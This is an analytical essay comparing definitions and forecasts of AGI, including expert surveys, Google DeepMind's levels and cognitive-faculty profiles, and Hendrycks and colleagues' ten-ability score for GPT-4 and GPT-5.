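The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. Its definition of AGI requires a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition omits the Ferrari task but raises the standard everywhere else, because a system that was only average in one of these occupations would not qualify.

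The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on short-range questions.

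The condition is easy to miss when people quote these dates. If an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The expert's overall probability therefore reaches 50% only after 2050. For the panel, this calculation is only approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

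A poll that used a looser definition got very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. On that definition, 22.3% said that AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. "A wide range of tasks" is a much lower bar than "every occupation", but the poll was also small and its respondents were not the institute's panel, so the definition can't explain all of the difference.

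### RAND's classification

Sarma and colleagues sort existing definitions into eight kinds. Five concern work: doing most economically valuable work, carrying out most human professions as well as a typical person, matching the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, automating AI research, and doing original science at expert level. "Cognitive capability equivalence" compares a system with a well-educated adult across several mental abilities, and is the most clearly multi-dimensional of the eight. "Autonomous goal-pursuit" requires a system to form and pursue complex goals without being told how. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, such as a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

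They also separate three stages that a forecast might be about: a capability first exists, widely adopted products use it, and it measurably affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Their own report mixes up the definitions. Its summary correctly links the 2047 date to machines that outperform people at every task. Its chapter on definitions, however, uses the wording of an older survey, describing high-level machine intelligence as carrying out "most human professions" as well as a typical person. A later chapter attaches this wording to the 69-year gap. A reader who relied on that chapter would think researchers expected a much weaker system in 2047 than they did. The report also gives about 2050 as the median date for "AGI" in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which projects computing power, but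 says elsewhere that her model is about transformative AI.

### Disagreement about the future and about the question

Comparisons that change only one thing at a time show roughly how much the wording matters. In the latest AI Impacts survey, switching from tasks to occupations moved the date by 56 years among researchers recruited in the same way at the same time. Sarma and colleagues estimate that different framings of the same definition, such as asking for the probability by a given year or the year that matches a given probability, change the date by 10 to 15 years. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was released, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved by 12 or 13 years. On the same question, the medians of the institute's experts and superforecasters were only three years apart.

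So most of the difference between a headline date of 2030 and one of 2098 could easily come from the questions. Other comparisons are harder to interpret. The Metaculus median for general AI is about 20 years earlier than the institute's median for experts, but the two forecasts differ in their tests, forecasters and month, and in whether they assume AGI arrives before 2100. No one can say how much each difference contributes to the gap.

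Similar medians can also hide a lot of real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 survey in which the institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous mathematics problems) by 2040. A quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. There is little room for dispute about whether such a problem has been solved, so these experts disagreed about the future rather than about what the question meant.

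Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), who work with Anthropic, found the same between groups in *The AI expectations gap*. They report that 91% of Anthropic's staff but only 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. People may differ over what counts as "Nobel-level", but hardly by enough to explain a gap of 52 percentage points. Answers to the question about work are harder to compare. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. A programmer and a nurse could answer differently and both be right, because they are judging different jobs.

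Better definitions would therefore close much of the gap between published dates but leave most of the disagreement among individuals. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view, noting that people with similar training who work in the same organisation with the same data still come to very different conclusions.

### Forecasts of a multi-dimensional score

None of the AGI questions that Metaculus listed in October 2026 resolves on a multi-dimensional score. The two main questions come closest, since a system has to pass each of four separate tests and can't make up for failing one by excelling at another. But each test is a single task, chosen partly because it was easy to check, and the four together don't measure distinct abilities. In the general question, the knowledge test averages scores across subjects, so strengths can offset weaknesses within that test only.

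Forecasters do predict benchmark scores. The same list includes a question about the highest score on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, before 2027, with a median of 96.5%. A question about a cognitive profile would need a fixed set of tests for every ability, results from a human reference population, an aggregation rule, and someone committed to testing new systems for years. Task lists avoid most of this work by using benchmarks that other people already run, but they depend on those people continuing, and people have stopped running *Montezuma's Revenge*.

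## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and cognitive profiles

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to describe how far a system has progressed toward AGI, whereas forecasting questions treat AGI as an event with a date. In 2023 they published a grid of levels based on tasks, and in 2026 a method for comparing a system with people on ten mental abilities. Several researchers, including Legg, worked on both. The two proposals set different standards for "human level", and few people would meet either.

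### Six principles

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI and drew six principles from them. One principle is that a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, so AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. Another is that a definition should require both breadth and depth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could handle many subjects and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that this breadth is not enough if a system writes code or does mathematics unreliably.

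The third principle requires metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, but not physical work. Morris and colleagues use the word broadly, to cover learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They consider learning essential to generality because developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use.

Under the fourth principle, a system counts as AGI if it could do the work, even if law or custom keeps anyone from using it. This rules out tests like the $100 billion profit threshold reported in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Under the fifth, tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, including social and artistic ones, even if they are harder to score. The last principle is to describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint, as engineers do for self-driving cars.

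The same system can receive two ratings under the principles about potential and realistic tests. Morris and colleagues put the image generator DALL-E 2 at their "Expert" level, but say it may be only "Competent" in practice, because most users find it too hard to write the prompts that produce its best pictures.

### The grid

Google DeepMind's grid has five levels of performance for AI systems, plus a level for tools without AI, such as calculators. Each level is divided into narrow systems, which handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general systems, which handle a wide range of mental tasks, including metacognitive ones.

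| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Google Assistant | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
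| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the people it is compared with. From the Competent level upwards, those people are adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, they must be literate and fluent in English. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd defends this kind of comparison by arguing that employers fill most jobs with specialists, not people picked at random.

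The reference population therefore changes with every task, and no one belongs to all the groups. A good tax accountant is probably unskilled at translating Korean, reading X-rays and designing bridges. On a broad enough list of tasks, she would match unskilled people on most and skilled people on a few. Morris and colleagues describe the chatbots of 2023 the same way. A Competent AGI would be more like a staff of average professionals from different fields than like one average person.

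Morris and colleagues don't always apply this standard. They justify the Expert rating for DALL-E 2 by saying that its images are better than most people can draw. But the grid requires a comparison with skilled adults, and drawing better than most people is much easier than drawing better than 90% of illustrators.

A system's overall level is the standard it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include, whether some should be required, and what share a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are also bad at some things.

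A system's level can depend on the share of tasks on which it must meet the standard. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a system reaches at least the 50th percentile on 92 of them, the 90th on 70 and the 99th on 20. On the remaining eight tasks, it only matches an unskilled person. The system is an Expert AGI if it must meet a level's standard on more than half of the tasks, a Competent AGI if it must do so on 90%, and an Emerging AGI if it must do so on 95%.

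The grid's two axes, performance (depth) and generality (breadth), both come from the same task results. The grid is therefore closer to a task-based definition with an adjustable standard than to a multi-dimensional one.

An adjustable standard is useful for comparing other definitions. Morris and colleagues put Legg's definition (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do) at the Competent level and the definition in OpenAI's charter at the Exceptional level. The second placement seems too high, because the charter only requires outperforming "humans", and a system at the 60th percentile of skilled adults would already outperform most of them.

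### What later versions say

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots as Emerging AGI. They judged the chatbots Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but not at most tasks, including mathematics and those that require factual accuracy. They called these ratings approximate because there was no standard set of tasks for determining them.

The current version of the paper keeps the same ratings. It cites work from 2025 and renames the fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", but its examples of general AI are still chatbots from 2023, and its discussion of them is still dated September 2023. Morris and colleagues did not reassess newer models for the 2025 update, so Todd reads too much into it when he treats it as evidence that AI had still not reached the Competent level. His own observations from early 2026 are better evidence. He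 thought AI was still worse than almost all humans at managing projects longer than a couple of days and at learning from experience beyond about a week.

### Autonomy as a separate scale

OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, from 0 to 5, which describes how people and AI divide the work. At level 1, AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker. At level 2, it is a consultant that does a substantial part of the work when someone asks. At level 3, people and AI collaborate as equals. At level 4, the AI leads while a person gives guidance, and at level 5 it works fully autonomously.

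More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy practical, but people still choose which level to use. For example, a driving instructor may want a pupil to steer a car that could drive itself. Under the charter, a company could arguably keep a system from counting as AGI by making it ask permission at every step, but this would not change the system's rating on the grid.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI agents on autonomy, generality, the complexity of their goals and their power to affect the world. Their ratings show how far autonomy and generality can diverge. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equipped with tools, gets 3 for each, while a Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy but only 2 for generality, because it needs less supervision but can do far fewer things.

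### Generality in degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to classifying systems as simply narrow or general. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an agent's likely effects requires knowing how general it is. They propose five grades of generality above a null grade for systems that cannot do any task.

| Grade | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
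| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

The objection is a fair criticism of the grid, which has only two columns, but less so of the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be any size. The five grades also separate a Go program from a self-driving car, though both would fall in the grid's narrow column.

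But the grades are coarse where it matters most for AGI. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a grade, even though Claude could operate a browser and carry out much longer sequences of actions. "Mastery" is also undefined, so two assessors could easily disagree about whether a system has mastered a domain. Morris and colleagues define performance precisely but breadth vaguely, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do the reverse. Reporting how many domains a system handles at each percentile would avoid both problems.

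### Ten faculties instead of a list of tasks

In the 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues replace the open-ended list of tasks with ten mental abilities, which they call cognitive faculties. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, similarly defines AGI as a system that can show "all the cognitive abilities humans can", according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*.

Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Executive functions include planning, holding back an unsuitable response and switching between ways of thinking. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several basic ones. For instance, working out why a colleague has gone quiet in a meeting takes perception, memory and reasoning.

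The list of abilities comes from research on people, and it doesn't always fit machines. Language models take in text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or touch it. Burnell and colleagues add text perception to the list, and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They expect to revise the list as AI systems develop abilities that people don't have.

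The method has three stages. Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty that vary in format and difficulty. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible. The tasks should also be held out, or kept private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training. An independent body should check both the tasks and the results.

Next, a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. This sample stays the same for every faculty, unlike the changing groups of skilled adults in the 2023 grid.

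Finally, evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. If it scores higher than 700 out of 1,000 people on memory, it is at the 70th percentile for memory.

### Why there is no total

Burnell and colleagues report the ten results as a cognitive profile and don't combine them, whereas a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and others turns ten abilities into one percentage. Burnell and colleagues cover every faculty because they hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any one of them will probably be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. An average could hide such a weakness, just as the invented System A's nine strong scores outweighed its lack of long-term memory. A total would also need a weight for each faculty, and Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to find out how much each one matters in practical work.

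Combining scores is harder to avoid within a faculty. A single memory score has to cover facts, past events, skills, remembering to do something later and forgetting outdated information. Burnell and colleagues say the simplest method is to aggregate the results of the separate tasks, though they think a statistical model might work better. With simple aggregation, a system that knew more facts than anyone but could not recall yesterday's conversation might still score above the human median for memory, so a profile with ten scores can also hide a serious gap.

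The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones. One has clear weaknesses, another scores above the human median on every faculty, and the third outperforms the best person in the sample on every faculty. The paper therefore proposes a way to measure progress but doesn't show how far any current model has come.

### Attempts to build the tests

Burnell and colleagues say that useful tests already exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but that there are large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026, they announced that Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, were offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026) describes one entry, a benchmark for executive functions. Entries like this could supply tasks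 for the first stage of the method, but someone would still have to recruit and test the human sample.

Some researchers have adopted the list of faculties without the method. *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper about control software for AI agents, shows which of the ten faculties the software affects and which it leaves to the underlying model. This describes what the software contributes and is not a profile in Burnell and colleagues' sense.

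Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) come closest to producing a set of real profiles in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They started with their own list of 18 capabilities, which overlaps with the ten faculties, and assembled 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much each question demanded of each capability, from 0 to 5. A statistical model then used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate how demanding a question could be before the system was likely to fail. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres predicts her next jump better than knowing that she has cleared 85% of her attempts.

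Profiles of six AI systems showed larger differences between abilities than between model families. This supports reporting a profile for each system, because a ranking by total score would show the differences between model families but hide the larger differences between abilities.

The study also shows how hard it is to measure abilities separately. Prunty and colleagues dropped two capabilities because the two models that rated the questions agreed too little on them. One was attention and inhibitory control, and the other was prospective memory (remembering to do something later). They merged the remaining 16 capabilities into eight because questions that demanded one often demanded others too. Attention is also one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, so their framework may have similar problems. But Prunty and colleagues reused old benchmarks, while Burnell and colleagues want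 new tasks that isolate each faculty.

The profiles also lack a human baseline. Prunty and colleagues designed their rating scale so that most adults would meet a demand at level 1 and only a small minority would meet one at level 5, but they don't claim that the levels match actual shares of the population. Their results therefore cannot show whether any of the six systems is above the human median in any ability.

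### How many people are above the median at everything?

One of the patterns Burnell and colleagues describe could easily become a pass mark for AGI, although they don't set one. They say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties has shown that it can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people in the sample would be above the median on all ten.

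If the ten faculties were independent, a person's chance of being above the median on all of them would be (1/2)^10, so about one person in 1,024 would pass.

In reality, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together.) The chance of passing can then be found without a computer. Give each person eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve, Z₀ to Z₁₀, and calculate their ten faculty scores as

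score on faculty i = Zᵢ − Z₀.

Any two of these scores share Z₀, which accounts for half the variance of each, so their correlation is 0.5, as required. Each score has a median of zero, so a person is above the median on all ten faculties only if the other ten numbers are all larger than Z₀, that is, if Z₀ is the smallest of the eleven. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

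Numerical calculation gives the results for other correlations.

| Correlation between every pair of faculties | Share of people above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.3 | About 1 in 27 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.7 | About 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

These correlations are assumed for illustration, and real faculties would not all be equally correlated. But the general result doesn't depend on the exact figure, since about five people in six would fail even at a correlation of 0.7.

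### What this means for "human level"

If the correlations between abilities are 0.5, only about one adult in eleven would do at least as well on all ten as the invented System B, which performed like the median adult on each. The median adult on each ability is a different person, so someone who matched all of them would be unusually well-rounded.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses". If scores on different faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the description would apply to ten out of eleven people in their sample, most of whom presumably manage their jobs and lives well enough. It fits a system near the bottom of the human range much better than one at the 49th percentile for attention. A pass mark at the median would treat these two systems alike, though their profiles would show the difference.

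Errors in the tests make passing even harder. Burnell and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty: badly designed tasks, tasks that don't isolate the intended faculty, and randomness in AI systems' answers. Suppose a system really is above the median on all ten faculties, and each test has a 95% chance of correctly placing it above the median on that faculty. If the errors are independent, the system will pass all ten tests only about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

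Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty. If scores on different faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one adult in 100,000 would reach this standard. Hassabis has suggested a harder one, the "Einstein test", in which an AI system that knows only what people knew in 1911 must develop general relativity. Almost nobody who has ever lived could do that, so a system could fail the test and still have all the abilities of a typical person.

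A lower pass mark would be closer to what typical people can do. If a system had to reach only the 10th percentile on each faculty, about 35% of people would pass if the faculties were independent (0.9^10), and about 60% if every pair had a correlation of 0.5. A system that passed would have no faculty far below the normal human range, but it could be worse than almost 90% of people at all ten, and few would accept such a system as AGI.

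One good argument for expecting more of an AI system than of a person is that people who work together can make up for one another's weaknesses, while copies of the same model are likely to share theirs. In a group of five people chosen at random, there is a 97% chance that at least one is above the median for any given faculty. A company that plans to use one model throughout its business might therefore reasonably require it to be above the median on every faculty. But this would be a requirement for replacing a group of people, and it is much stricter than being as capable as a typical person.

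## A definition from human intelligence testing: ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), published five months before Burnell and colleagues' framework, scores two models on a different list of ten abilities and adds up the results. It defines AGI as an AI system with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. Total scores range from 0% to 100%, and only 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

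The paper's 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence behind the ten abilities.

### Factor analysis and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The theory is named after three psychologists, Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among scores on many tests by a smaller number of hidden abilities, or factors.

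Suppose several hundred people take two verbal tests (vocabulary and general knowledge) and two spatial tests (mental rotation and jigsaw puzzles). Scores on the two verbal tests correlate at 0.56, and so do scores on the two spatial tests. Scores on a verbal test and a spatial test correlate at only about 0.25 to 0.32. A simple explanation is that the verbal tests measure one ability and the spatial tests measure another.

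The strength of the link between a test and an ability is the test's loading. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on verbal ability and general knowledge has a loading of 0.7, and nothing else connects them, their correlation should be the product:

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

A verbal test and a spatial test are connected only through the correlation between the two abilities. If that correlation is 0.5, and vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on verbal ability and mental rotation has a loading of 0.8 on spatial ability, then the two tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.32.

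Researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with the correlations and looking for a small set of factors and loadings that would produce them. They can then repeat the analysis on the factors themselves. For example, one general ability would explain the correlation of 0.5 between verbal and spatial ability if both had loadings of about 0.71 on it, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

The result is a hierarchy. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes McGrew's version as having general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle, and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. For example, visual processing is a broad ability, and finding a path through a maze draws on a narrow ability beneath it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They say that almost all major intelligence tests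 given one-to-one have followed it, explicitly or implicitly, since revisions in the late 1990s and 2000s, though they also refer readers to its critics.

Factor analysis finds the ways in which people differ. If everyone had an equally good memory, memory would not appear as a factor, however much people relied on it. Factor analysis of human test results also does not show whether AI systems differ from one another in the same ways.

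Hendrycks and colleagues changed the list of 16 broad abilities. They merged two kinds of knowledge into one, counted storing long-term memories and retrieving them as separate abilities, and left out smell, touch and bodily movement. They made these omissions because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or motors. But *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), which uses the same theory to judge the generality of computer models, keeps a sensory and motor domain on the grounds that having a body is central to human thought.

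Aguilera Briones points out that borrowing an existing theory has one clear advantage. Psychologists fixed its structure before anyone tested an AI system on it, so nobody can quietly drop an ability after seeing a bad result. But he separates the theory's independent origin from the later choices Hendrycks and colleagues made when they adapted the tests to machines and set the weights, which evidence for the theory doesn't support.

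### The scores

Each ability is worth ten percentage points.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
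| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new facts, rules, stories and lists | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, and not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, reasoning about and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition, a natural voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
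| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-5 a total of 58%, while its discussion gives 57%. The difference comes from working memory, which the summary table lists as 5 points even though the scores for its parts add up to 4. The project's website uses 57%.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. The largest single gain was 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning. Vision and hearing together added another 10, mostly because GPT-4 could not take in sound or images when Hendrycks and colleagues scored it. Part of this large improvement therefore came from developers connecting new kinds of input. GPT-5 still fell 43 points short of a full score, and 22 of those points were for various kinds of memory.

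The profile is jagged, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to training data. Models do best at knowledge, language and mathematics, where there is a vast amount of text to learn from.

### How a grader awards the points

The definition lists tasks but does not provide a finished test. Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability's ten points among narrower abilities, usually in units of one or two. For each narrower ability, they give sample questions and often a pass mark on an existing benchmark. A grader decides whether the system can do the task. For some items, a good benchmark result is necessary but not enough. For others, it is enough as long as the model has not memorised the answers, which graders can check by rephrasing the questions.

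Anyone can do this by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this an advantage because fixed datasets seldom cover everything they are meant to measure, and companies sometimes train models on very similar questions.

The drawback is that scores depend on who does the grading. GPT-5 gets two of its points, for example, for a voice that sounds natural and not robotic. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people could publish different scores for the same model, and leave readers to decide whose judgment is reasonable. But they don't report how closely two graders would agree, although Patwardhan and colleagues did so for GDPval. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects to testing each system only once. This matters because, as Burnell and colleagues note, an AI system can produce very different results when it repeats the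 same task.

Because of the pass marks, some progress doesn't change the AGI score. To get the two points for visual reasoning, a system has to score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, including one called SPACE. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025 on part of SPACE, which added nothing to the AGI score. Adam Khoja is also one of the definition's 33 authors. A model gets all four points for avoiding hallucinations, or made-up facts, if it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of the questions in a factual quiz. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30%. A successor that reduced this to 6% would be much more reliable but would still get no points.

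### Mathematics: ten points out of ten

In mathematics, each of the five areas is worth two points, one for basic ability and one for proficiency.

| Area | Basic ability | Proficiency | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculations with numbers of up to five digits | Word problems | 2 | 2 |
| Algebra | University entrance exam (SAT) | School competitions | 1 | 2 |
| Geometry | University entrance exam (SAT) | School competitions | 0 | 2 |
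| Probability | University entrance exam (SAT) | Undergraduate problems | 1 | 2 |
| Calculus | First advanced course at American high schools | Second advanced course, and calculus with several variables | 0 | 2 |

In one of the undergraduate problems, an airline has accepted 12 reservations for a plane with 10 seats. Seven passengers will certainly come, and each of the other five has a 50% chance of coming. There will be too few seats if at least four of the five come. This happens in 6 of the 32 possible combinations, so the probability is 18.75%.

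A grader can rely on benchmarks for arithmetic, algebra and geometry. A score above 95% on GSM8K, a set of word problems, earns both points in arithmetic, subject to the usual checks for memorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues give sample problems for probability and calculus, but no pass mark.

No system can earn more than ten points for mathematics, even if it proves new theorems. This cap limits how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The invented System A, for example, averaged 117 despite having no long-term memory. With each score capped at 100, its average would be 90, and it would fall short of AGI.

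A system can score 100% only by passing every item, so strengths can make up for weaknesses only in lower scores, where the total measures progress.

The items are also harder than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. They include multivariable calculus, which many people with degrees have never studied. Full marks on finding rules require a score at the 90th percentile of a human population on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, so roughly nine in ten people would lose points on that item.

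Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose abilities that well-educated people frequently have, rather than combining all those people's knowledge into one superhuman standard. They also say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not merely someone with a college degree. Both statements can be true, because many educated adults could pass any one item but hardly anyone could pass them all. Similarly, few people are above the median on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties.

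### Long-term memory storage: no points out of ten

The items for long-term memory storage are closer to everyday life than those for mathematics.

| Item | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linking names, faces, voices and facts | 2 | Recognise a person by voice and give the name |
| Following personal preferences | 1 | Keep using the Oxford comma without a reminder |
| Learning a procedure | 1 | Encrypt a message with a cipher taught earlier |
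| Recalling a story | 1 | Explain the plot and motives in a 3,000-word story |
| Recalling a film | 1 | Explain why the characters acted as they did |
| Recalling events | 1 | Say which of two subjects the user brought up first |
| Recalling a short sequence | 1 | Repeat a phone number or a limerick |
| Recalling a set | 1 | List 10 to 20 words in any order |
| Recalling a design | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram |

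The tester presents the information in one session and asks about it in another, with external tools switched off. Between sessions, the system must go through 48 hours' or a week's "worth of experiences". The delay is therefore measured by how much else the system has taken in, so leaving it idle for two days would not be a fair test.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all of these items. Khoja and Hiscott explain that developers freeze such models after training, so a conversation doesn't change what the model knows. A user who explains a new accounting format in one session has to explain it again in the next.

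The testing rule doesn't settle whether a file of notes that the product keeps and reads at the start of each session counts as an external tool. Hendrycks and colleagues give internet search as an example of an external tool, and suggest that long-term memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings as it gains experience. The file falls somewhere between the two, like the notebook that someone might add to System A's harness. A grader might award several points if the file were allowed, but would award none if it counted as a tool.

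### A human standard without a human sample

For the word list, a system's answers must be at least 90% complete and 90% correct. With a list of 20 words, the system must recall at least 18 after two days of other activity and add no more than about two that were not on the list. Many well-educated adults would probably fail, but how many is unknown because Hendrycks and colleagues give no human results for these items.

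Burnell and colleagues make this objection when they list the definition among existing efforts that lack "robust comparisons to human performance". Hendrycks and colleagues describe the level that a well-educated adult should reach, rather than testing a sample of people, and they set that level in several ways. The pass marks for speech recognition and for working out what others believe come from published human results, while those for the five visual benchmarks are all 80%. People average 88.9% on the part of SPACE that Khoja and Hiscott cite, so a system could pass with a score slightly below the human average. To meet the standard for remembering lists, by contrast, a person would need to be exceptionally good at it.

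The objection is right. Without a human sample, it is hard to interpret the exact percentages as a distance from human ability. The missing sample matters most for scores in the middle, such as GPT-5's 4 out of 10 for vision. It matters less for extreme scores, because a model that remembers nothing from the previous session, for example, is below any reasonable human standard.

Burnell and colleagues also say that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues don't score social skills separately, but they test some of them under other headings, with empathy under common sense, facial expressions under vision, and understanding of other people's beliefs under reasoning. Metacognition is a clearer gap. The closest item is the one on hallucinations, since a system can avoid making things up only if it can tell when it doesn't know, but this is a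 small part of what Burnell and colleagues mean by monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.

### Capability contortions

People can use GPT-5 for long projects even if it has no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to "capability contortions", in which a system's strengths make up for its weaknesses and give a misleading impression of general ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is the use of long context in place of memory. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. Users can paste in an entire codebase or weeks of correspondence, and the model can answer questions about it as if it remembered it. This substitutes one of the ten abilities, working memory, for another, long-term storage. They argue that this approach requires a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task requires days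 or weeks of accumulated information.

The other example is using search in place of recall. Many products look up relevant documents and add them to the model's context before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this conceals two weaknesses. The model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that it can keep updating. Looking up facts helps with the first weakness but does little for the second. For instance, a searchable archive might contain every email from a client without the model having learned how that client likes to work.

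For someone who only wants a particular task done, a workaround that succeeds is as good as the ability it replaces. People also use diaries and search engines, and nobody calls these contortions. But a definition of AGI is supposed to describe what a system could do on other tasks too, and workarounds are a poor basis for that if they fail in different circumstances from the ability they replace. For example, a person with a good memory can manage without their diary for a day, but a model without its context has no substitute for it.

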